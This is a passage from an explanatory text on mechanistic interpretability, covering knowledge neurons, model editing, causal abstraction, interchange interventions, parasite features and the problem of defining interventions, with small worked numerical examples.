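Some researchers proposed that facts are stored in much smaller locations than a layer. According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Dai and colleagues argued in 2022 that two to five MLP neurons hold a fact, and called them knowledge neurons. As evidence, they showed that setting these neurons' activations to zero made the correct answer less likely and left most other answers nearly unchanged.

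Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar in BERT, an early Google language model. They found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words such as "several" that the researchers had not used in the search. It also made "scattered" less likely, although that word can describe a singular noun, which suggests that the neuron partly tracks which words tend to occur together. Suppressing neurons found this way reversed the model's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence in at most 5.2% of cases.

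ROME's factual edits worked far more reliably on the original prompt than on closely related ones, where they often failed. After an edit meant to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME's edits work in one direction only, and that a model stores the two directions of a fact separately. If so, the Ottawa example is expected, but the toothache example remains a problem because only the wording of the subject changed. Whether such a pattern counts as "knowledge" depends partly on the definition. For a causal claim, it matters more that the edit changes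 the answer to one prompt but not to another with the same meaning.

Hase and colleagues suggest that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues disagree and expect that understanding more of the network, including its attention layers, would give people better control.

### Editing random locations and known ones

Editing random locations as well is a natural way to test the missing premise. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, did this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B. Following an earlier method, they trained a classifier on each attention head's activations and chose the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose classifiers best distinguished true answers from false ones.

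Adding a vector that pointed from false answers towards true ones at the chosen heads made the model more truthful, but doing so at random heads often had no noticeable effect. This difference may be due to poor edits at the random heads rather than their location, because the same activation statistics determined both the choice of heads and the vectors.

Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best edit they could at each location. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, and editing 16 random heads often did too. They then sampled 24 single heads at random and found five that were as effective, although the classifiers had not rated any of the five highly. If the same proportion held throughout the model, about 210 heads would work. The other 19 sampled heads did worse, so location made some difference, but no head was uniquely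 responsible.

They conclude that a successful edit provides "little to no evidence" that a location encodes the behaviour. It shows localisation only in the trivial sense that editing there can change the behaviour. A stronger claim would be that the location is unique or at least necessary. This distinction matters to anyone who wants to monitor truthfulness by watching only those heads. The experiment covers one behaviour and one way of choosing heads, but one counterexample is enough to show that the inference is invalid.

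Location can matter. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with one billion and seven billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group update only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They therefore knew which weights had been trained on each group's details without relying on a method for finding facts. If they had used such a method to identify the weights, they could have tested only whether two methods agree.

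They then used existing unlearning methods, which aim to remove information from a model, to try to erase the details of three groups. The methods did well when judged by the models' outputs but mostly missed the right weights, and later attacks could recover the details. When they restricted a simple method to the right weights, it erased the details thoroughly and resisted such attacks. Location therefore seems to matter more for removing old information than for changing an answer. This may also help explain why Hase and colleagues found no useful link between tracing and erasure, since they measured only whether the answer became less likely, not whether someone could recover it.

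The answer key also has limits. It records only where training wrote the details, and other weights must help turn them into an answer. Ordinary training also does not confine each person's details to their own 5% of the weights. The kind of behaviour may also matter. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that choosing weights by their apparent role helps more with factual knowledge, which depends mainly on MLP layers, than with skills that depend on attention. Its explanation is that further training shifts the responsible parts less in MLP layers.

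### Making every emoticon look surprised

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD, their method for splitting weights into rank-one pieces, to edit a language model by hand. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". This was difficult because characters such as the colon also occur in ordinary text, where the model's predictions should stay the same.

They found six subcomponents in layer 2 that were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, and chose one of them. Since a subcomponent adds U(V·a) to its layer's output, the researchers could keep V and replace only U. The new vector is based on u₀, the direction that raises the score of "o":

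new U = −α u₀ / ‖u₀‖

Here ‖u₀‖ is the length of u₀, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because V·a is negative when this subcomponent is active on an emoticon. If V·a is −2 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent adds 6 units in the direction of "o", and if V·a is zero, it adds nothing.

For comparison, they trained low-rank updates (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning, for the same matrix. Each training example contained the first character of an emoticon and the 20 tokens on either side. The training rewarded the model for predicting "o" after that character and penalised other changes. The researchers measured side effects on the tokens surrounding emoticons and on text in general, and compared these side effects at similar levels of success.

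| Fine-tuning examples | Fewer side effects near emoticons | Fewer side effects overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fine-tuning | Hand edit |
| 947 | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |

The hand edit worked, but fine-tuning on enough examples controlled the model better. Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them, so they call the example "cherry picked" and the work very preliminary. They used the first interpretable editing technique they tried, and suspect that some side effects arose in the layer between the edit and the output. They think such edits could still be useful when labelled examples are scarce or when people want to understand the change.

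The result supports the researchers' account of V, because an edit that depends on V·a could hardly have worked this well if V·a were often large in unrelated text. It provides much less evidence about the original U, which they discarded. To find out what U contributed, they would have to delete the subcomponent or vary its strength. Editing the other five subcomponents in the same way would show whether this one had any special role.

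The measurements also depend on the decomposition. The researchers used the chosen subcomponent's causal importance to select the fine-tuning examples, and they measured success only on tokens where the subcomponent was active, so an emoticon on which it was inactive would not count as a failure. A set of emoticons chosen independently of the subcomponent would be a stricter test.

### From control to explanation

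A successful edit shows that giving these weights these new values produces the intended behaviour under the tested conditions. This control may be all an engineer needs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. The emoticon edit fits the practical part of this definition, since the researchers used what they knew about V. But fine-tuning achieved better control without that knowledge, so success alone is not evidence of understanding.

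A claim about what the weights originally did needs further tests. One checks specificity, meaning whether the edit changes only what it should. Cao and colleagues measure how much of an edit's effect falls on the features they meant to change, then divide this by the result for randomly chosen components. A ratio of 1 means the chosen components did no better than random ones. Wang and Veitch's experiment suggests that the comparison should also use the best available edits at the random locations.

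Another test is whether the edit transfers to new inputs. In the three-path network, adding a bias of 3 to the output is a third way to raise z to 5 at x = 1.

| Edit | z at x = 1 | z at x = 2 | z at x = −1 | z at x = 1 if we also delete path 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the outgoing weight of h1 to 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete path 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Add a bias of 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

New inputs are enough to distinguish the bias edit from the other two. No input distinguishes the first two edits, but deleting path 1 as well makes their outputs differ, as the last column shows.

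The most informative test is to predict an edit's side effects before making it. Suppose one researcher thinks that path 1 computes the network's output while paths 2 and 3 cancel, and another thinks that path 3 supplies the output. The first predicts that deleting path 3 will raise z to 5 at x = 1, and the second predicts that z will fall. Deleting path 3 does raise z to 5, which supports the first account and counts against the second, although someone who only wanted z to be 5 would just call the edit successful.

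A researcher could test the emoticon subcomponent in the same way. Before changing U, they could list the places in ordinary text where V·a is most negative and predict that "o" will become more likely there. If the largest side effects occurred elsewhere, the account of the subcomponent would be wrong or incomplete, even if the edit made every emoticon end in "o".

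## Matching a network to an algorithm

To predict the side effects of an edit, a researcher needs an account of what the network does, and that account is often an algorithm. Researchers say, for example, that a network's weights implement a rule for carrying digits. This is a stronger claim than saying that the network gives the same answers as the algorithm, because different algorithms can give the same answers. To add three numbers a, b and c, one can add a and b first and then add c, or add b and c first and then add a. If a network implements the first procedure, some part of its internal state should function as the subtotal a + b.

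### Intervening and translating

Causal abstraction makes this idea testable. It treats the network as a detailed causal model and the algorithm as a simple one, and uses an alignment map to translate states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result:

- Intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state.
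- Translate the intervention, perform it on the algorithm, and let the algorithm run.

Geiger and colleagues write this condition as

τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M\*_ω(I))

M is the network, M\* is the algorithm, and I is an intervention. The function τ translates states, and ω translates interventions. "Solve" gives the values of all the variables after the model has run.

Suppose the algorithm first computes S = a + b and then T = S + c. The direct network has two hidden units and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no ReLUs:

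h1 = a + b
h2 = c
z = h1 + h2

The alignment map maps h1 to S, h2 to c and z to T. On the input (1, 2, 3), the subtotal is 3 and the answer is 6. On (4, 5, 6), the subtotal is 9. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace h1 with 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. Setting S to 9 in the algorithm also gives 12.

The regrouped network computes the same function with h1 = a and h2 = b + c. The table shows the outputs on (1, 2, 3) after a value from another input replaces the value of S or of one hidden unit.

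| Source of the new value | Algorithm, S replaced | Direct network, h1 replaced | Regrouped network, h1 replaced | Regrouped network, h2 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| (0, 2, 3) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Each unit of the regrouped network passes one test by coincidence, so passing a single test is weak evidence of a match. No alignment map could recover S from this network's hidden layer, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) produce the same hidden values, 1 and 5, but have different subtotals, 3 and 4.

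An abstraction can leave out detail by ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, or merging several values of a variable. For example, the short description of the three-path network is h = ReLU(x) and z = 2h. This description is an abstraction of the network if we translate h1 as h and ignore h2 and h3, because setting h1 to any value v gives z = 2v.

An algorithm can match a network's output on every input and still fail the condition above. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three kinds of simplification with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂, and it outputs half their sum. For 5 and 2, this is (3 + 0 + 7)/2 = 5. They simplify the network to an algorithm that checks whether x₁ is at least x₂ and outputs x₁ if it is and x₂ if not. They present this as an abstraction,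 but it fails the condition. Suppose we run the network on 2 and 5, and replace the first two hidden values with those from 5 and 2. The matching change to the algorithm sets its check to true, so it outputs x₁, which is 2, while the network outputs (3 + 0 + 7)/2 = 5.

### What this means for weights

The same test applies when we change a parameter instead of an activation. In the direct network, the outgoing weight of h2 is 1. If we change it to 2, the network outputs 3 + 2·3 = 9 on (1, 2, 3). In the algorithm, the matching intervention replaces the second step with T = S + 2c, which also gives 9.

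At the level of algorithms, a causal claim about parameters therefore means that, under a given alignment map, changing particular weights to particular values has the same effect as replacing one step of the algorithm with another. The match should hold under further interventions. If we also insert the subtotal from (4, 5, 6), both the edited network and the edited algorithm give 9 + 6 = 15.

Two edits with the same effect on outputs can match different changes to the algorithm. We could also double c's contribution by changing the incoming weight of h2 from 1 to 2. The output on (1, 2, 3) is again 9, but h2 is now 6 instead of 3. This edit matches a change in how the algorithm reads c, before it adds anything. We can distinguish the two edits by forcing h2 to be 3. The network with the edited outgoing weight still outputs 9, and the one with the edited incoming weight outputs 6.

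### How researchers run and score the tests

Researchers test a match with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input but replace some of its activations with those from a run on a source input. They make the same replacement for the matching variable in the algorithm, then compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the outputs agree. If every source is the same as its base, the interventions change nothing, and the score is the network's ordinary accuracy at reproducing the algorithm's outputs.

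Geiger and colleagues show how to construct the alignment map for such tests. The researcher chooses which units belong to each variable and how to translate the inputs. These choices determine the rest of the map, because the values of a variable's units on an input translate into the value that the algorithm's variable has on the same input. The match fails if the same activations would need two different translations, as in the regrouped network. Activations that no input produces have no translation, so the tests use only values taken from actual runs.

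Geiger and colleagues use a task called hierarchical equality as their worked example. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether those two answers are the same. They designed a network by hand to implement this algorithm. Four units in its first hidden layer correspond to whether the first pair matches, and four to whether the second does. The map between the network and the algorithm ignores the next layer.

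Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. It requires a measure of how far apart two results are, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarize these distances, such as the average or the worst case. These choices matter because an average accuracy of 95% may reflect scattered errors or a match that always fails on one kind of input.

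Often no group of units corresponds to a variable. The mixed network computes

h1 = a + b + 2c
h2 = a + b
z = ½h1 + ½h2

This is again a + b + c. The value of h2 is S on every input. But replacing h2 alone with 9 on (1, 2, 3) gives (9 + 9)/2 = 9 instead of 12, because h1 also contains the old subtotal. We can fix this by describing the hidden layer with the coordinates p = h2 and q = (h1 − h2)/2, which equal S and c. Setting p to 9, leaving q at 3 and converting back gives h2 = 9 and h1 = 15, so z = 12.

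Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and other colleagues developed, finds such coordinates through training. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the alignment map until swapping the chosen coordinates produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure interchange accuracy on pairs of inputs not used in training. The map must be reversible so that the altered coordinates can be converted back into activations. The original method allowed only rotations and other maps that preserve lengths and angles.

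### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They prove that such a map always exists under five assumptions:

1. One can list the possible inputs one after another, as one can with all finite texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
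3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables.
5. Without any intervention, the network gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

So every interchange intervention on the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. This holds for any algorithm that computes the right function, so passing interchange tests does not show which of these algorithms the network uses.

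A small network shows how this is possible. Let a, b and c be single digits, and let

h1 = a + b + c
h2 = 100a + 10b + c
z = h1

This network adds the three numbers in one step, and h2 has no effect on the output. But h2 identifies the input (it is 123 for (1, 2, 3)), so we can build an alignment map that works like a lookup table. For (1, 2, 3), one coordinate holds the value that S would have, and another holds the code 123. If we swap in S = 9 from (4, 5, 6), we get a combination of coordinates that no input produces. We can therefore choose which activations the map converts it back into, such as h1 = 12 and h2 = 0.5, a value of h2 that no input uses. The network then outputs 12, as the algorithm would.

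The same method works for an algorithm that computes D = a − b and then D + 2b + c. On the input (4, 5, 6), D is −1. Using that value while keeping b = 2 and c = 3 should give −1 + 4 + 3 = 6, so we choose activations with h1 = 6. By this standard the network implements both algorithms, although it never uses a subtotal or a difference.

The assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores the rounding of numbers in a computer. The third can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, though in practice models seem able to produce all their outputs. They prove only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples or that a map found this way would work on new inputs. They describe the map in their proof as a form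 of extreme overfitting.

### Does a rock implement every computation?

Philosophers have debated a broader version of this problem. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves from state to state by fixed rules. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B and A. A rock is in a slightly different physical state each second, so we can label its first three states A, B and A. Under these labels, the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton.

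David Chalmers replied in 1996 that whether a system implements a computation also depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances. The automaton's rules specify what follows A whenever A occurs, but nothing guarantees that the rock would always follow those rules. He conceded that a system with little more than a clock and a dial could meet this requirement for any automaton without inputs. He therefore also required each state of a computation to have several parts, with each part corresponding to a separate part of the physical system.

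Causal abstraction imposes the first requirement, because it tests what happens under interventions. It imposes the second if each variable has its own group of units. A learned alignment map relaxes the second requirement, since it can mix all the units in a layer before dividing them among the variables. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues relies on this mixing. Its conclusion is weaker than Putnam's, because the network must already compute the right function, and a rock does not.

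### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find such maps. Using a small network trained on hierarchical equality, they compared three kinds of alignment map: one that assigned individual neurons to variables, a linear one, and a non-linear one made from a reversible neural network. The apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both equalities fitted the first two layers much better than the third, which might suggest that the network uses those variables early on. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer.

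A network with random weights reached over 80% with the most complex maps. Another algorithm, which copies the first object to an intermediate variable, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even on the trained network. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for this case. Whether or not they are right, this result shows that a map that must exist in theory may be hard to find.

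They also studied several smaller Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names occur in the same order in both sentences. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to complete such sentences. Non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of every size tested, and the alignment was perfect for models with random weights.

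The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout, including before training started. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later, and linear maps came close to it only once training was complete.

By the strict definition, a model that cannot do a task cannot implement an algorithm for it. Replacing a variable's value with the value from the same prompt changes nothing, so an untrained model would still give its usual wrong answers. Such a model can get a perfect score only because the tests use swaps between different prompts, where the alignment map can perform the computation itself. Checking first that the model performs the task would exclude these cases, but the theorem would still apply because it already assumes that the network performs the task.

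### Fitting the tested inputs with the wrong cause

An abstraction can mislead even when its alignment map is simple. Jørgensen gives an example in a forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*. A model has two inputs, X1 and X2. It copies X1 to X3 and X3 to the output X5, so X2 has no effect on the output. We consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

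The proposed abstraction is a chain in which Y1 determines Y2 and Y2 determines Y3. Its alignment map matches X2 to Y1, X3 to Y2 and X5 to Y3. X2 is the wrong input, but all the tests succeed. For example, on (0, 0), setting X3 to 1 makes the model output 1, and setting Y2 to 1 makes Y3 equal to 1. The error appears only on a new input such as (1, 0), where the chain predicts 0 and the model outputs 1.

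Jørgensen argues that an abstraction should do more than work for the inputs it was meant to cover, because the purpose of looking inside a network is to learn how it computes, so that one can predict what it will do on other inputs. A commenter suggested adding the condition X1 = X2 to the explanation. Jørgensen agreed that this would make the explanation's predictions correct, but not that it would make the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

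Another commenter pointed out that no set of tests can guarantee what happens outside it, since a second model could always behave identically on the tested inputs and differently on the next one. Jørgensen agreed but called this unsurprising. The puzzle is more troubling because X2 has no effect on the output even for the two permitted inputs. Setting X2 to 1 while X1 stays at 0 would reveal this immediately, but only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are allowed. The same mistake could occur in the addition example if a and b were equal in every test, because a unit that computes 2a would then give the same results as one that computes a + b.

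### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* (2026) that even linear maps can give false matches. They consider a language model that chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, and an absurd algorithm that chooses "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. No competent model of English uses this algorithm. But the model's activations may have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can connect these two directions, giving a false match.

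The connection works because a linear interchange reads from one direction and writes to another:

h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

The vector r determines which difference between the two inputs counts, and w determines the direction of the resulting change. For example, suppose masculine subjects have the value −1 and feminine subjects +1 along the gender direction, and the model chooses a singular verb when the value along the number direction is below 0. "The man" has a number value of −2. Let r be the gender direction, and let w be the gender direction plus twice the number direction. Swapping from "the woman" into "the man" gives a difference of 2, which raises the number value by 4 to +2, so the model writes "are". Swapping between two masculine subjects changes nothing, as the absurd algorithm requires.

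Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can always produce one if, along the first direction, the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and each group is compact enough. Swaps between groups must move the activations far enough to change the output, and swaps within a group must not. Rotations can also produce parasite features, but only under stricter conditions, because they read and write along the same direction and so cannot amplify a small difference.

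The experiments used a rotation followed by a general linear map on just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this map could make a subject's gender control the verb on sentences held out from training. In Qwen2-1.5B, it raised the odds of the intended verb form by a factor of about 17 at the best layer, compared with about 8 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map raised the odds by a factor of around 12, so restricting the search to rotations gave no protection in that model.

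A more plausible algorithm than the gender one may have the same problem. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the hypothesis that a model adding two-digit numbers uses a variable for carrying the one. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to 11, so there is a carry. If we swap in "no carry" from 18 + 11, the answer should fall to 81. Rotations did not find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that gets over 99% of such sums right, but the slightly more flexible map did.

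Sutter and colleagues give several reasons to think that this was a parasite feature. The same kind of map could use the presence of a carry to change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy, although no sensible method of addition works that way. Deleting the two coordinates the map had found lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. After deleting two random coordinates, the average accuracy was 99.12%.

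They also varied the activations along these two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. The normal activations lay in a region where the answers stayed the same, and the direction that separated carries from non-carries was perpendicular to the one that changed the answers. When they examined genuine subject-verb agreement in the same way, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

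Since 7 can be added as easily as 10, the interchange score would be high whether or not the model had a carry variable, so a high score is poor evidence for one. The model could still have such a variable, and Sutter and colleagues accept that it may represent one non-linearly. The deletion result is more direct evidence that the model does not need the coordinates they found, although other parts of the model may have compensated for the deletion.

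Their definition is also partly informal. It requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model, and they give sufficient conditions for this instead of a general test. For gender and verb number, we can judge this from what we know about English. The judgment is harder for carrying, because a carry should change the tens digit.

Another version of the network that adds three numbers shows why people disagree about such cases. The spare-unit network computes

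h1 = a + b + c
h2 = a + b − c
z = h1

S is half the sum of h1 and h2, and c is half their difference. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and set S to 9 in these coordinates, h1 becomes 12 and h2 becomes 6, so the output is 12. Every other interchange test also succeeds, and the map is a rotation apart from scale. However, h2 has no effect on the output, and h1 alone does not determine S.

In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described similar cases as interpretability illusions, because the intervention relies on a direction that has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a network can represent a variable along a direction that partly overlaps with an inactive one. On their view, the hidden layer represents S and c, and the output weights add them. The parasite argument avoids this dispute when the two directions can be shown to concern unrelated things. It helps less with the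 spare-unit network, because S and c both belong in the sum.

### Restricting what counts as a match

The most common way to avoid trivial matches is to restrict the alignment map to individual units, rotations or linear functions, so that the theorem about arbitrary maps no longer applies. But the restriction assumes that the network stores its variables in a particular way, which is often something researchers want to find out. If the assumption is wrong, they will miss real variables. In the mixed network, for example, no rotation lets us replace S correctly by swapping one coordinate, although the simple linear map above does. There is also evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Rotations can also produce parasite features, so a strict limit may exclude genuine matches and still allow some false ones.

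Researchers can instead require the match to hold on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low, which suggests that the map had memorised the names. This requirement would also expose the error in Jørgensen's puzzle, as long as the new inputs include (1, 0) or (0, 1). However, it takes more data, and the researchers have to decide how different the new inputs should be. A test with inputs that are too different would reject a correct account of a mechanism that the network uses only on a narrow range of inputs.

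Testing a map on new inputs does not rule out parasite features, however. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, researchers trained a map to make the model judge a review as positive or negative according to whether it was about entertainment or food. The map still worked when all the nouns and adjectives were new, and on average it made the intended judgment about 37 times more likely relative to the other one. The map used a general difference between the two topics, so it generalised well even though the topic should not have influenced the judgment.

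Another option is to prefer simple maps without banning complex ones. The Pythia results give this some support, since simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned the task. But it is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. If a linear map reaches 90% accuracy and an eight-layer map reaches 100%, there is no accepted rule for deciding which gives the better account of the network. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from activations. Some proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, or how long a description it needed, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved. They recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear variables.

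We can also check claims about parameters by editing weights. In the direct network, doubling the weight from c to h2 changes the translated value of c but not S. In the spare-unit network, doubling the weight from c to h1 also raises the output on (1, 2, 3) from 6 to 9, but it changes the translated S from 3 to 4.5. To double c without changing S, we would also have to change the weight from c to h2, even though h2 never affects the output. The algorithm still matches the spare-unit network's activations exactly, but adding a, b and c in one step gives a better account of what the network's weights do. This check takes more work because each claim about a step in the algorithm needs its own edit and prediction.

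## What counts as intervening on a high-level variable

"Set this weight to 0" specifies an action completely, so two people who carry it out on the same network end up with identical networks. "Remove the component that detects plurals" leaves open which changes to the network count as removing that component and nothing else.

Suppose a language model has a hidden unit d that is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. The unit feeds a verb score and a pronoun score, both equal to 2d − 1. A positive score selects "are" or "they", and a negative score selects "is" or "it". For a plural subject, three reasonable ways to remove d give three different results.

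| Action | Verb | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| Set d to 0 | is | it |
| Set the weight from d to the verb score to 0 | is | they |
| Replace d with its mean of 0.5 | Tie | Tie |

A researcher who thinks the plural detector controls only verbs could insist that the action in the second row is the real removal, and that setting d to 0 "also disturbed the pronouns". Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that this kind of argument threatens causal models in general. An intervention such as do(B = 5) is an operation on a model's equations, while an experiment is an action in the world. Someone has to decide which actions count as which interventions, and the paper calls a rule for deciding this an interpretation.

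### An experiment that cannot fail

They illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which follow a joint normal distribution. Both have mean 0, A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. He is sure there is no hidden common cause, but he can't tell whether A causes B or B causes A. Sofia is sure A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1.

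After Omar's first attempt, A has mean 2 and variance 4, B has mean 0 and variance 7, and their covariance is 3. Sofia points out that B is not 5, so he has not done what she asked. After his next attempt, B is always 5 but A is always 1. Sofia replies that he has intervened on A as well. After his last attempt, B is always 5 and A has mean 0 and variance 1. Sofia accepts this as the right intervention and concludes that she was right about A and B.

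But she would have rejected any other result. Once B is always 5 and A has its old distribution, the joint distribution is fixed, whichever quantity causes the other. Omar's original data fit both of these models:

A causes B: B = A + e, where e has variance 1
B causes A: A = B/2 + e′, where e′ has variance 1/2

In the second model, setting B to 5 gives A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. Someone who believed that model could use Sofia's rule just as easily.

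| Result when B is always 5 | Sofia (A causes B) | Rival (B causes A) |
|---|---|---|
| A is always 1 | "You also changed A" | "You also changed A" |
| A has mean 0 and variance 1 | Accepts | "You also changed A" |
| A has mean 2.5 and variance 0.5 | "You also changed A" | Accepts |

Jørgensen and colleagues call Sofia's rule the circular interpretation. Under this rule, an action counts as an intervention if it gives the chosen variables their intended behaviour, leaves every other variable's dependence on its direct causes as the model describes it, and creates no dependencies that the graph rules out. These conditions restate the mathematical definition of an intervention, but they hold exactly when the result matches the model's prediction. Every model that fits the undisturbed data therefore passes every experiment, so experiments cannot help us choose between them.

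### Four requirements that lead back to the circle

One might hope to find a better rule by listing what it should do. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four requirements for deciding when an action counts as one of the interventions on a given list:

- Matching: if an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention on the list, it counts as that intervention.
- Uniqueness: an action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
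- Stability: whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on what else is on the list.
- No new dependencies: an action that creates dependencies ruled out by the graph does not count as any intervention.

They prove that any rule that meets all four is the circular interpretation, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. Suppose an action counts as intervention d. Because the action creates no new dependencies, its results fit the model's graph. We can therefore construct an intervention b that predicts exactly those results, if necessary by replacing the function for every variable. We add b to the list. By matching, the action counts as b, and by stability it still counts as d. By uniqueness, b and d must predict the same results, so d predicted the action's results correctly, and no action that counts as d can contradict the model.

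### Five ways to let an experiment fail

A simplified example from the same paper shows why an escape matters for high-level variables. A heart disease score equals 2·LDL − HDL plus noise, where LDL and HDL are two kinds of cholesterol. A researcher who records only their sum, total cholesterol, finds that the score rises by 0.5 for each unit and proposes that total cholesterol causes the disease.

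| How to raise the total by 1 | Average change in the disease score |
|---|---|
| Raise LDL by 1 | +2 |
| Raise HDL by 1 | −1 |
| Raise each by 0.5 | +0.5 |

Under the circular interpretation, only the last action counts as intervening on total cholesterol alone, so the proposal is not refuted. The other two actions can count against it only if we give up at least one of the four requirements. Jørgensen and colleagues examine five rules that each give up at least one.

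One rule drops matching and allows only perfect interventions, which make a variable independent of its usual causes. The variables left alone must still depend on their causes, or keep their old distribution if they have no causes in the model. Under this rule, Omar's first attempt counts as giving A a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. Sofia's model predicts that B will have a mean of 2 and a variance of 5, but Omar found a mean of 0 and a variance of 7, so her model fails, and so does the rival model. The drawback is that a model that can describe every available action may still fail if some action cuts one variable off from its causes and only changes how another depends on its own.

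Another approach drops uniqueness and counts an action as an intervention on a variable whenever it sets that variable as intended and changes its usual behaviour, whatever else it does. Under this single-variable rule, Omar's second attempt, with A at 1 and B at 5, counts as setting B to 5, and both models fail. The rule is strict because any action that changes two variables can make a model fail.

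A compromise is to count only the simplest actions that the single-variable rule allows, which gives up both matching and uniqueness. If we want to know how smoking affects the heart, we should not study people who take up smoking and exercise together, because taking up smoking alone is simpler. But someone has to define simplicity without using the model. Suppose there are three places on the left, two with a reward and one with a penalty, and a model predicts that going left leads to a reward two times out of three. The model passes if the simplest action is to pick a place on the left at random, but fails if the simplest action is to take the fewest steps and the nearest place has the penalty.

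Under the rule that gives up stability, the verdict on a model depends on which interventions are listed. An action that matches nothing on the list counts as the highest-ranked intervention that the single-variable rule allows. If an action sets two unrelated variables to 0 and the list contains only "set the first to 0", the model fails because it predicts that the second variable will keep varying. The model passes if "set both to 0" is added to the list. Jørgensen and colleagues do not expect this rule to be useful and include it to show that the other requirements do not imply stability.

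The remaining rule allows actions that create new dependencies, so a model can fail, but only if its graph leaves some pair of variables unconnected. Omar's two candidate models each have only two variables and connect them, so neither can fail.

None of these rules is obviously right. A failed prediction may also mean that the interpretation was wrong and the model was right. However, if a researcher chooses a rule before the experiment, the results can at least show that they were mistaken.

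### Why networks are a partial exception

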